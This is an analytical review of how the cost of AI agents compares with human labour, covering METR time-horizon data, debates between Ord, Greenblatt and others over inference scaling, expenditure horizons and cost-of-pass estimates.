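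Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data. The chance of success is then 0.5^((*T*/*h*)^*k*), which is the same as Ord's model if *k* is 1. If *k* is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of *k* below 1 for every AI model, between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew the assumption of a constant failure rate.

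The choice of curve makes a big difference to the estimated cost of long tasks. In this table, the last column uses METR's S-shaped curve with an 80% horizon five times shorter than the 50% horizon:

| Task length | Constant failure rate | Declining rate (*k* = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *h* | 2*c* | 2*c* | 2*c* |
| 2*h* | 4*c* | 2.9*c* | 2.8*c* |
| 4*h* | 16*c* | 4.9*c* | 4.3*c* |
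| 8*h* | 256*c* | 11*c* | 7*c* |

If *k* is 0.6, doubling the horizon cuts the cost of a task four horizons long by a factor of only 1.7, from 4.9*c* to 2.9*c*. Prices falling 5- to 10-fold a year would cut it by the same amount in three to four months, about as long as the horizon takes to double. The claim that longer horizons matter far more than lower prices therefore holds only if the failure rate is nearly constant.

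We can't tell from METR's data whether the failure rate declines during a task. Ord pointed out in 2025 that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern, even if the failure rate on each task were constant. Zhao proves that such a mixture can produce the shapes METR usually finds. If that is the explanation, the lower costs in the table apply to a buyer who tries many tasks once each and accepts whatever succeeds. A buyer who needs one particular hard task done could pay much more.

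Repeated runs of the same task provide some further evidence. Zhao found no sign of a declining failure rate in them, and for some leading models the rate appeared to rise. That result depends on several assumptions, including that the early steps of a long task are no harder than those of a short one. It also disappeared in METR's newer data when Zhao included only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

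Zhao tested the assumption about early steps with chains of simple arithmetic. Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to 48 steps. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. When Zhao gave the model the second half as a separate task, with the correct intermediate result as its starting point, the error rate returned to about the level of the short task. This suggests that a long task can be harder from the start, and that dividing it up helps if someone can check the intermediate result, although these were not agent tasks.

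Results from another set of controlled experiments are closer to Ord's original model. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and found that a constant failure rate fit best for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped sharply beyond a critical length, and strong models were almost perfect up to that point. The steep costs in the first column of the table are therefore still possible for some kinds of work.

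### Thinking harder

An agent can also succeed more often by using more computation on each attempt, but the returns diminish. On many reasoning benchmarks, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of inference spending. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that 100 times as much inference typically raises a model's score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, an attempt that costs $1 at 20% success would cost $10 at 50% and $100 at 80%, so the cost per success would rise from $5 to $20 and then $125.

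Retrying is much cheaper if attempts are independent and failures are easy to spot. An agent with a 50% success rate that makes up to three attempts succeeds 87.5% of the time and needs 1.75 attempts on average. More reasoning per attempt is therefore most useful when repeated attempts fail for the same reason, or when checking results is expensive.

Ord argues that reinforcement learning has made AI progress more dependent on this kind of spending. The first models trained this way did reason better, but most of their gains came from learning to use much longer outputs well, about 30 times longer in one example. Those longer outputs raise the cost of every use.

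Ord compared spending on inference with spending on reinforcement learning, using two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. Each chart shows scores on a school mathematics competition as computation increases about 100-fold. Extra inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while extra reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. OpenAI's training curve for o3 has a similar slope, with a 10,000-fold increase raising the score from about 26% to 88%.

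Early reinforcement learning added little to total training compute because developers used very little of it compared with pretraining. By July 2025, the two used about the same amount of compute, judging by xAI's chart for Grok 4. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute 5.5-fold. Ord concludes that developers will have to rely mainly on more inference for further gains.

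In a reply for Epoch AI, Denain accepts much of this. Harder tasks often need more steps, and reinforcement learning has not obviously helped models do more of the work within each token. But Denain thinks the figure of 10,000 is based on weak data, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the horizontal axes and the charts contain few points. Better methods can also change the slope. In one study, a newer training method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one, though at much smaller scales than o1 or o3. Denain adds that OpenAI had little reason to use reinforcement learning efficiently while it was a small part of the training budget.

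The ratio of 10,000 to 100 is therefore a rough description of OpenAI's early reasoning models and may not apply to current ones. The argument that new abilities are often expensive to run at first doesn't depend on this ratio. Denain's main objection is that those costs fall quickly, which helps only buyers who can wait.

### What larger budgets buy

An agent may spend more on a longer task simply because the task requires more work. The forum post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates this from extra computation that raises a model's chance of success at a given task, which is the only kind that raises the hourly cost. In a comment on the post, Ord added that at low budgets some models' horizons seem to grow as the fifth power of computation or faster. At the fifth power, doubling the horizon would take about 15% more computation, and the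 hourly cost would fall by over 40%. At higher budgets, each model's returns diminish and its horizon eventually levels off, while a person's cost keeps rising in proportion to the length of the task.

Newer models can use larger budgets before this happens. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. At large budgets, newer models usually scored higher, solving harder tasks more reliably. METR (2026) also reports some evidence that new models help most at high spending, because they can reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier models at any price.

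On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon at 80% success from roughly 2 hours to 14. For a task at that horizon, the budget per hour of human work therefore rose from 1.25 million tokens to about 3.6 million. These budgets are maximums, and many runs would have used less, but the figures show how a model's hourly cost can almost triple when its user gives it tasks close to the longest it can do.

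Feedback affects how much a larger token budget helps. In the cybersecurity tests, the agents learned whether they had succeeded, and in half of the runs on the other benchmarks they learned whether each answer was correct and could try again. Feedback and retries helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks. On work that a program can't check, such feedback would add to the review cost. On HealthBench, which tests medical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget, so spending more barely helped.

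## Agent costs in METR's time-horizon data

METR records how much computing its agents use, so its data can help show whether their hourly costs have risen as time horizons have lengthened. Two analyses of the data reach opposite conclusions. Toby Ord found signs that the best agents were getting more expensive per hour of human work, and that one of them already cost more than an engineer. A reply to Ord found that agents complete tasks at the edge of their ability for about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend. The reply measures the cost of running a task better, but its 3% figure excludes failed attempts and review, and it compares agents with people who are new to the work.

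### How Ord read the cost chart

In December 2025, Ord pointed out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that forecasters were extending METR's trend without asking what the work cost. Over about seven years, the largest models had grown 4,000-fold and the number of tokens used per task about 100,000-fold. Large efficiency gains had offset some of this growth, but Ord thought it plausible that the cost of METR's best results had still risen exponentially. If horizons and costs both triple every year, an agent's cost stays the same fraction of a person's. If costs grow faster, METR's trend increasingly describes work that agents can do but few firms would pay for.

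METR deliberately runs models well past the point where more tokens help, so dividing its total spending by the horizon does not answer the question. When METR (2026) raised the limit from 8 to 32 million tokens per attempt for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the horizon barely changed. METR also gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens and saw only modest gains beyond 5 million.

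Ord therefore used a chart from METR's evaluation of GPT-5, which shows the horizon each model reaches at different levels of spending. METR makes such charts from a single set of runs with a large budget. For each spending level *C*, it counts every run that did not finish within *C* dollars as a failure and recalculates the horizon. This gives a curve *H*(*C*), the horizon an agent would have had if METR had stopped every run at *C* dollars.

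Ord defines the hourly cost as *C*/*H*(*C*). Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, so all points with the same hourly cost lie on a straight line with a slope of 1, and lines further to the left are cheaper. For each model, Ord found the cheapest line that touches its curve and called the point of contact the sweet spot. Below the sweet spot, doubling the spending limit more than doubles the horizon. Above it, the horizon grows more slowly than the limit, so the hourly cost rises. (Ord also describes the sweet spot as the place where diminishing marginal returns set in, but they set in earlier. The sweet spot is where the average cost per hour is lowest.)

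The curve eventually flattens. Ord marks the start of this plateau with a saturation point, where the slope has fallen to one tenth. At that point, spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%, so the hourly cost rises by about 9%. Ord acknowledges that the choice of one tenth is arbitrary, but what METR's headline horizons measure is closer to the saturation point than to the sweet spot.

| Worker | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost at longer horizons |
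|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | about the same |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | – |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of the plateau |
| GPT-5 | – | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |

GPT-5 needs a spending limit of about $10 per task to reach a time horizon of 45 minutes, and about $240 to reach two hours. A horizon less than three times as long therefore requires almost 25 times the budget.

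### Ord's conclusion and its limits

Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at their sweet spots and at their saturation points, although the correlation was weak. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially and that METR's trend depended partly on growth in inference spending that could not continue. If so, real-world use of agents would fall further and further behind the trend.

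The lag depends on how quickly prices fall after a model's release. At $350 an hour, o3 costs 2.9 times as much as the engineer. If the price of that capability then fell 5- to 10-fold a year, it would match the engineer's cost in about six to eight months, not counting failed attempts. The lag would keep growing only if each new record cost more relative to wages than the last. If the ratio of cost to wages doubled every year, the lag would grow by about four to five months a year.

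Epoch AI objects that Ord's analysis includes only models that were the best available at release, so it leaves out these later price falls. This makes the analysis less useful for estimating long-run costs, but Ord's claim about a growing delay is about the cost of a capability when it first appears.

The price estimates are a bigger problem, because METR had based the costs of o3 and GPT-5 on those of o1, an especially expensive model. Ord was puzzled that OpenAI's models looked so much more expensive than Anthropic's and xAI's, and suspected that the OpenAI figures should be several times lower. If o3's true price were a quarter of the estimate, its cost would fall from $350 an hour to $88, less than the engineer's rate. The same correction would weaken or remove the rising trend, which relies largely on o3 and GPT-5.

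Ord checked a second METR chart, which counts tokens instead of dollars and includes more models. Longer horizons were still associated with more tokens, but the gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others was smaller, as one would expect if the dollar estimates were too high.

METR warns that comparing token use between models can be misleading because it runs different models in different scaffolds. A scaffold is the program that passes a model's commands to its tools and returns the results. METR ran Opus 4.5 in ReAct, a simple scaffold that takes one action at a time. It ran GPT-5 in Triframe, where one copy of the model gives advice before every step, others propose actions, and others rate the proposals. The agent carries out only the best-rated action, so GPT-5's token count includes a lot of text that never becomes an action.

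Some curves also jump upwards at the end, because METR reminds agents to submit their work when they are about to run out of tokens. If an agent found a correct solution much earlier but kept checking it, it counts as a failure until it submits, which makes the solution look more expensive than it was.

Two months later, Ord was more cautious, writing in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026) that the METR data gave only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". Ord added that METR's horizons might keep rising partly through higher inference spending, since the benchmark does not account for cost, and expected an appreciable slowdown from 2027 rather than in 2026.

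In the same discussion, Basil Halperin asked what the cost data mean for buyers who need much more than 50% reliability. If an agent has a constant failure rate and completes 70-minute tasks half the time, it completes one-minute tasks 99% of the time. Ord answered that if the longer task costs $100, the shorter one should cost a seventieth of that, or $1.43. The hourly cost is the same, so a rise in hourly cost would also affect short, reliable work. But with the declining failure rate that Hamilton found (*k* = 0.6), the same agent would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about four seconds.

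### Larger tasks or more computing per hour

In his February 2026 post *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Greenblatt questions whether rising bills are a problem. If one agent does one-hour tasks for $4 and its successor does four-hour tasks for $16, the bill has quadrupled, but both agents cost $4 per hour of human work, about 3% of the engineer's $120. Such progress can continue indefinitely without making agents less competitive.

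If the successor costs $64 to run on the four-hour task, it costs $16 an hour, or 13% of what the engineer costs. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for this case, where the gain comes from spending more relative to the human cost. This can happen only a few times, because another fourfold rise would bring the agent to 53% of the engineer's cost, and one more would bring it to more than double the engineer's cost.

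Greenblatt expects an agent's cost to rise roughly in proportion to task length, as a person's does, until the agent nears the limit of its ability and returns diminish. A better model extends the proportional range to longer tasks. Where answers are easy to check, an agent might be able to go beyond that range at a worse rate. For example, it might use eight times the computing to double its horizon, which would quadruple its hourly cost.

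The charts in the post use invented data to explain the idea. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 came from larger tasks, but thinks some advances relied on much heavier spending relative to human cost, probably including those behind the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. One commenter doubted that the proportional range would extend as far in ordinary jobs. An engineer who knows the product can rule out many approaches immediately, while an agent without that knowledge has to spend money exploring them.

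Ord replied that the curves for OpenAI's models in METR's charts often cross, so a newer model can be cheaper at one horizon and more expensive at another. For example, o1 does better than o3 or GPT-5 when the token budget is small. He added that sweet spots and saturation points could become more expensive per hour even when a newer model beat the older one at every budget.

The hourly cost at the saturation point can rise even when a given task gets cheaper. Suppose an old model levels off at a one-hour horizon with a $10 limit, while a new one reaches one hour at $5 and levels off at four hours with a $100 limit. The hourly cost at saturation has risen from $10 to $25, but a one-hour task now needs half the budget. The hourly cost at the sweet spot can't rise in this way. If the new model does at least as well at every budget, its hourly cost at the old model's sweet spot can't be higher,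 so its own lowest hourly cost can't be higher either. If the lowest hourly cost does rise, the new model must be worse than the old one at some budgets, and a buyer with one of those budgets can keep using the old model. Greenblatt made a similar point to another commenter, saying that the best deal available at each horizon can only improve as long as older models stay on sale.

Greenblatt also argued that METR's curves do not show the best an agent can do for a given amount of money, because METR gives the agent a large budget and works out afterwards what would have happened if it had stopped early. An agent with $5 to spend might skip an experiment or submit its first working solution, whereas one with $100 has no reason to hurry. If METR gave agents small budgets from the start, the curves would probably rise sooner. Ord agreed that this was a good point. METR's charts therefore overstate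 the budget needed for short horizons, by an unknown amount that may differ between models.

### The cost of tasks that agents completed

The 2026 reply to Ord uses METR's public records of individual runs instead of the curves. It estimates the cost of each run from its token count and divides this by METR's figure for the human cost of the same task. For each model, it then takes the median ratio across successful runs on tasks within about a quarter of the model's time horizon.

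For current leading models, the median ratio of agent cost to human cost was roughly 3%. With human labour at $120 an hour, that is $3.60 of computing per hour of human work. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours, and the result was similar with a wider or narrower range of task lengths. The ratio also stayed well below 1 for tasks at each model's 80% horizon, although o1 and o1-preview were noticeably more expensive there.

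Within each model's successful runs, cost ratios did not rise with task length and, if anything, fell. The reply attributes this mostly to selection, because the few long tasks a model solves are probably easy for it. This makes the fall hard to interpret. But successes on long tasks are also what raise METR's horizon, so if they are cheap, expensive successes cannot be driving the trend.

### How a spending limit inflates the hourly rate

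GPT-5's costs show why the two methods disagree. In the reply's data, its median cost for a successful run on a task of one to two hours was $1.29, or $0.86 an hour for a 1.5-hour task. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a spending limit of at least $10 per task before its horizon reaches the same range. For a 1.5-hour task, $10 is $6.67 an hour, almost eight times as much.

The spending limit is higher than the usual cost because METR's horizon depends on tasks of every length. A success on an eight-hour task raises the fitted curve and so lengthens the horizon, which is the point where the curve crosses 50%, even if that point is at two hours. Once GPT-5's limit passes $10, most further growth in its horizon comes from successes on tasks of 4 to 16 hours. The limit has to be large enough to pay for those tasks, but Ord's method divides it by the much shorter horizon.

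Suppose an agent costs exactly $1 per human hour on every task, has a two-hour horizon, and also solves a few eight-hour tasks. A limit of $4 per task would turn the eight-hour successes into failures and lower the measured horizon below two hours. Restoring the full horizon requires a limit of $8. Dividing that limit by the two-hour horizon gives $4 per human hour, four times the agent's actual hourly cost.

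Differences between runs add to the problem because the limit must cover the expensive runs at each length, while most runs cost much less. By the reply's estimate, Ord's method overstates the median hourly cost of successful runs near the horizon by a factor of 9 for some models and 64 for others. If the factor were the same for every model, the dollar figures would be wrong but Ord's trend would still hold. In a small sample, a sevenfold difference between models is enough to create or hide a trend. The reply suggests that the error is smaller at the sweet spots but gives no measurements there.

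Better data change the estimate for GPT-5 even more. In the reply's version of the chart, GPT-5 reaches a horizon of about two hours with a limit of roughly $10, or $5 an hour by Ord's method. Ord read $120 an hour from the earlier chart at the same horizon. Both figures divide the limit by the horizon, so the 24-fold gap must come from the data, including the prices borrowed from o1 and METR's later revision of its tasks and horizons.

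The spending limit still helps estimate the cost of failures, because a failing agent may keep running until it reaches the limit. If GPT-5 succeeds on half its attempts, a successful run costs $1.29 and every failed run uses the full $10, each success costs $11.29 on average, including the failures and assuming that attempts are independent. If failed runs also cost $1.29, the average is $2.58. For a 1.5-hour task, that is about $1.70 to $7.50 an hour, and Ord's method gives a figure near the top of this range. When the reply included failed runs, the median ratios rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3 but changed little for most other models, which suggests that most models are closer to the bottom of the range. Even $7.50 an hour is only about 6% of the engineer's rate.

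### Progress under a spending cap

The reply also tested whether horizons would have grown more slowly if buyers had refused to pay more than a small share of the human cost. It defines an affordable horizon as the longest task for which

P(success) × P(cost below the cap, given success) ≥ 50%.

It estimates the two probabilities separately because they move in opposite directions as tasks get longer. Success becomes less likely, but a successful run becomes more likely to fit under the cap, which rises with the cost of having a human do the task.

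For models since 2024, the affordable horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, both with costs capped at a quarter, an eighth or 1/32 of the human cost and with no cap. At an 80% chance of success, it doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months. These differences are small compared with the effect of METR's (2026) update to its task suite, which reduced the doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

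At $120 an hour, the tightest cap allows $3.75 per hour of human work. Suppose a firm has 100 tasks at the affordable horizon and lets an agent try each once, stopping it at the cap. Computing costs at most about 3% of what the firm would pay people to do all 100 tasks. The agent finishes 50 and employees do the rest, so the total is about 53% of the original labour cost, before review. The firm still saves money if checking each attempt takes less than about 47% of the time a person would need to do the task.

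This result is the reply's strongest evidence against Ord's forecast of a growing lag. If agents had reached longer horizons mainly by spending more relative to wages, a tight cap would have slowed their progress. But the 1/32 cap excludes some of the expensive models, so the trend under it relies on fewer models. METR's agents also weren't trying to save money, and some might have solved the same tasks for less if they had been told about the cap.

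### Weaknesses in the 3% figure

A buyer pays for every run, so the average cost matters more than the median. If nine successful runs cost $1 each and a tenth costs $20, the median is $1 but the average is $2.90. Because costs vary between runs of the same task, as described in the previous section, the median may understate the average. Failed attempts also raise the cost of each success. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures cost as much as its successes, a computing cost of 3% of the human cost becomes 6% per success. Even with these additions, computing costs remain well below the human cost.

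The token prices are also rough. METR's records give only a total token count for each run, so the reply assumes that half the tokens are input and half are output, and averages the two list prices. Most of an agent's tokens are usually repeated input, which sellers discount heavily. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the reply's method gives $9 per million. If 90% of the tokens were repeated input at a tenth of the normal price, 8% new input and 2% output, the cost would be $0.81 per million. The reply found its estimates reasonable when compared with the exact costs METR had recorded for a few tasks, so the error in METR's runs is probably much smaller than in this example.

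Pricing errors that differ between models could affect the trend. The reply took its prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, which listed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at twice Anthropic's own price. Overstating the cost of an older model makes any later rise look smaller. Correcting one or two models probably wouldn't reveal a steep rise, but the data cannot rule out a mild one. Differences between scaffolds also affect the reply, since it found no data that held them constant. According to the reply, these differences would have to change costs several-fold to alter the result.

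The choice of human baseline affects the size of the ratio more. METR's contractors start each task without knowing the code, and in an early METR test on issues from its own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A cost ratio of 3% against contractors would become 15% to 54% against such an employee. If each success took two attempts, the top of that range would slightly exceed the employee's cost. The test timed both groups on only four issues, so these figures suggest that the ratio could be much higher for staff who know the code, but they don't reliably estimate how much higher.

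METR's tasks also come with programs that score the answers. In the same early test, METR's staff took an average of 3.5 minutes to judge each solution an agent produced. At $120 an hour, that review would cost $7, more than five times the $1.29 that a typical successful GPT-5 run cost on a task of one to two hours. For most of these issues, review was still much quicker than doing the work. On tasks with less clear goals, agents would probably also try more wrong approaches, which would raise the computing cost.

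These corrections raise the cost ratio for every model, but they would produce a rising trend only if they were larger for longer tasks or newer models. The cost of review might well grow with task length, for example if a reviewer of a week-long project has to reconstruct many earlier decisions. The reply's finding of no upward trend applies to computing costs, and METR's data can't show whether the full cost has followed the same trend.

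### A controlled comparison across models

The UK AI Security Institute's tests hold more conditions constant than METR's do. McFadyen and colleagues ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 in the same scaffold, with the same token limits, on five benchmarks, and added cybersecurity results from a similar set-up. They split the improvement between generations into three parts: how many tasks a model could solve in at least two of its attempts, how reliably it solved them, and how many output tokens it needed.

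Newer models solved more tasks on all six benchmarks in this analysis and were more reliable on five. They used fewer output tokens per solved task on four, including both software benchmarks, with no clear change in token use on the other two, FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The pattern was similar on tasks every model could solve, so a different mix of tasks does not explain it. This supports Greenblatt's view that newer models mostly extend the range of work they can do, rather than spending more on the same work.

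Larger token budgets also appear to help little with software. On SWE-Bench Pro, almost doubling the usual maximum of 16 million tokens raised scores by only 0.3 percentage points. On FrontierMath, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens added almost 12 points. Heavier spending may therefore explain more of the progress in mathematics than in METR's tasks, which are mostly software.

However, McFadyen and colleagues counted output tokens, while much of an agent's bill comes from input tokens. A newer model that writes fewer tokens can still cost more if its developer charges more per token. The study also did not compare costs with human times, so it can't give a cost ratio at the time horizon.

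### What controlled cost data would need

In July 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its time horizon does not fully specify how much agents or people may spend. This matters little if agents stop making progress at a cost well below the human cost, but a lot if they are still making progress when their spending reaches it. Partly for this reason, the same post introduces the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people and agents achieve the same improvement.

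METR also describes how to measure the underlying curves. Agents and people should know their budget and how the evaluator will score them, because someone with a week plans differently from someone with a day. A curve from one long run can be compared with one from separate runs at different budgets only if knowing the budget would not change how the agent works. Costs should include everything the task requires, such as compute for experiments. Evaluators also need to say whether every task gets the same budget or agents can save money on easy tasks and spend it on hard ones.

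To settle the dispute with Ord, METR could give several generations of models the same tasks in comparable scaffolds, with separate runs at perhaps 1%, 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the human cost. It would record what each run actually cost, including failures, and report the average cost per success. Setting up each model well would matter as much as using the same set-up for all of them, since METR's preliminary evidence suggests that GPT-5 does better in Triframe and Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct. To measure the full cost of an accepted result, METR would also have to time reviewers and include people who already know the work.

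The results should cover both tasks of a fixed length and tasks at each model's own horizon. Costs for a fixed length would probably fall, as other capability prices have, and neither Ord nor Greenblatt disputes that. They disagree about tasks at the horizon. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested comparing how fast costs and horizons double. If the horizon doubles every three months and the cost of a horizon-length task doubles every four, then in a year the horizon grows 16-fold, the cost grows 8-fold, and the hourly cost halves. If the cost doubles every two months instead, it grows 64-fold, and the hourly cost quadruples, as Ord feared.

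## People and agents compared on the same work

Cost ratios usually compare the cost of running an agent with an estimate of what a person would have cost. A few studies also measure how much people and agents each achieve as they spend more, or include the cost of checking and redoing the agent's work. On tasks that agents can do, these studies find that computing is usually a tiny part of the cost. Whether an agent saves money depends mostly on how often its work is good enough and how long a person takes to check it.

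### The budget at which people do better

An agent's expenditure horizon on a problem is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. To find the horizon, METR needs two curves showing how results improve with spending, one for the agent and one for people.

METR compared people and agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contestants must all use eight H100 chips and reach the same loss on the same kind of text, but they can change almost anything else about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two.

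For the human curve, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six records took about 142 hours and cut training time by 9.8% in total, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind every record from the code and related discussion. Those estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%, but they were too low for the six records from the interviews, so METR multiplied them all by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, each further 1% costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. This cost stayed about the same as training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR draws the human curve as a straight line.

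The true cost of human progress could be much higher. Contributors sometimes build on published research, and METR does not count the work that went into that research. METR's interview notes also list about 500 hours of background thinking and discussion by one contributor over the year, although its main text gives only "several days". The 500 hours average about 28 for each of that contributor's 18 records, which is more than the direct work on an average record in the interviews.

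For the agents' curve, METR gave six models the record code from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to improve it. The money paid for the models' tokens and for the chips that ran their experiments. In most runs, the chips took 70–90% of it. An agent that tries hundreds of variants will find some that look faster by luck, so METR reran each claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared in the reruns, so their horizons are zero. The other four models had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

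These figures depend heavily on the human rate. METR recalculated them for the two strongest models at three rates, and dividing each horizon by the rate gives the agent's improvement at that budget:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8: horizon | Improvement at that budget | GPT-5.5: horizon | Improvement at that budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
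| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.3% | $2,300 | 0.9% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.4% | $9,400 | 0.9% |

METR argues that changing the human rate should affect the improvement at the crossing point less than it affects the horizon. That holds if people cost more than METR assumes, because both agents had almost stopped improving by the crossing point. But it doesn't hold if people cost much less, because the agents then stay ahead only for about the first hundred dollars.

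The table also shows how quickly the agents' gains levelled off as spending increased. GPT-5.5's improvement was the same at $9,400 as at $2,300. Opus 4.8's curve rises by about 0.1 percentage points between $3,300 and $14,400, while the extra $11,100 would buy an improvement of more than 4% from people at METR's main rate.

Running an agent twice does not double the gain, even if the agent beats a person on a $1,000 budget. METR compares the work to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the low apples but cannot reach the high ones, so a second run adds little. A person picks more slowly but can reach more of the tree. On two older benchmarks that METR cites, RE-Bench and PaperBench, agents also led at small budgets and people at large ones.

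Some of the agents' gains were also of little use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The best of these was GPT-5.5's overhaul of how the program loads its training text. The maintainer would have rejected others as too brittle, such as a change that stopped training as soon as the loss reached the target. If only the acceptable changes count, Opus 4.8's speedup falls from 1.3% to about 0.8%. People could achieve that for about $2,000, so Opus 4.8's horizon would be shorter than $3,300.

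METR lists further limits. The method needs a problem with a clear score, results that are inexpensive to check, and steady progress, which much research lacks. The starting code already included some work by AI, which leaves fewer easy gains for the next agent. Developers may also have trained their models on the speedrun. In trial runs from a 2024 record, the models appeared to have memorised improvements that contestants made after that record, though METR found no sign of this in the main runs.

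METR tested agents working alone, but most researchers use AI as an assistant, and METR has not measured what a person and an agent achieve together on this problem. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR did not test the models that followed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, such as Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizons are therefore out of date as a measure of the best agents. If an agent ever beats people at every budget, the curves will no longer cross and the agent will have no expenditure horizon.

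### Why different measures rank agents differently

A companion note by METR compares the expenditure horizon with other ways to summarise the same curves. In an invented example, a person earns one point on a task for every $100 of paid work. Agent A reaches 8 points for $50 and never improves further. Agent B scores nothing below $400, reaches 8 points at $400, and peaks at 12 points for $700.

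| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Score with $100 | 8 | 0 |
| Score with $1,000 | 8 | 12 |
| Cost of reaching 8 points | $50 | $400 |
| Cost of reaching 12 points | cannot reach it | $700 |
| Expenditure horizon | $800 | $1,200 |
| Largest saving compared with a person | $750 | $500 |

Agent A does better on half of these measures and Agent B on the other half. A score at fixed spending depends on the budget the evaluator picks, unless all the agents stop improving well below that budget. Most studies of falling prices use the cost of reaching a fixed score, which cannot be calculated for an agent that cannot reach that score.

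The expenditure horizon does not require choosing a single budget or score, but it favours agents with a high ceiling, even if they save little money before reaching it. It is also unstable when the two curves run almost parallel, because a small error moves the crossing point a long way. The largest saving is closer to what a buyer cares about. Here a buyer would use Agent A for the first 8 points, which saves $750, and then pay a person for any further points. METR nevertheless prefers the horizon because it is easier to explain and estimate.

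The relative cost of reaching a fixed score is the most direct measure for predicting when AI will undercut wages. Agent A reaches 8 points at one-sixteenth of the human cost, and Agent B at half. Unlike the horizon, this measure still works once agents beat people at every budget.

### Cheaper than a person or out of reach

If agents' returns flatten as suddenly on other tasks as they did on NanoGPT, there should be few tasks that agents can do but people can do more cheaply. Cunningham (2026), an economist at METR, writes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents in general can broadly either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all.

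Cunningham concludes that the share of a company's budget that goes to AI is a poor guide to how much of the value comes from AI. Suppose that spending *E* on agents produces value *V*, and that a firm keeps spending until the last dollar returns exactly one dollar. The elasticity of *V*, the percentage rise in value from a 1% rise in spending, then equals *E*/*V*. If the elasticity is 0.2 for agents and 0.8 for people, a firm that spends $100 on agents and $400 on people gets $500 of value from each, so agents account for a fifth of the spending but half the value. The calculation assumes that the two values can be added together, so it leaves out cases where agents make people more productive.

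Cunningham supports the claim more with reasoning about returns than with data. A weaker version, which Cunningham considers easier to test, is that returns to spending diminish faster for agents than for people at every budget. The NanoGPT results fit the weaker version. The cost ratio of about 3% on METR's software tasks fits the stronger version, but it covers only tasks that agents completed, so it cannot show how many more they could have completed with a larger budget.

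### The cost-of-pass framework

Further evidence comes from Erol, El and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-of-Pass*, who priced models and human experts on the same problems. A model's cost-of-pass is its cost per success on a single problem,

*v* = *C*/*R*,

where *C* is the cost of one attempt and *R* is the chance that it succeeds. If a model never succeeds, the cost is infinite. Erol and colleagues then add a human expert, who always succeeds at a known price, and assign each problem to whichever is cheaper. The average over all the problems is the frontier cost-of-pass.

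They estimated the experts' prices from typical pay and working times. For a problem from the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics competition, they assumed 12 minutes at up to $100 an hour, or $20. For a GPQA Diamond science question, they assumed 35 minutes at $100 an hour, or $58. They ran each of ten models from 2024 and early 2025 eight times on each problem.

| Model | Cost of one AIME attempt | Success rate | Average cost per problem, with an expert for the rest |
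|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.0002 | 12.5% | $15.33 |
| GPT-4o | $0.01 | 14.6% | $14.01 |
| o1 | $0.52 | 72.5% | $2.85 |
| o3-mini | $0.02 | 77.1% | $2.03 |

An attempt with o1 costs over 2,000 times as much as one with the small Llama model, but using o1 lowers the total bill by four fifths, because fewer problems go to an expert at $20 each.

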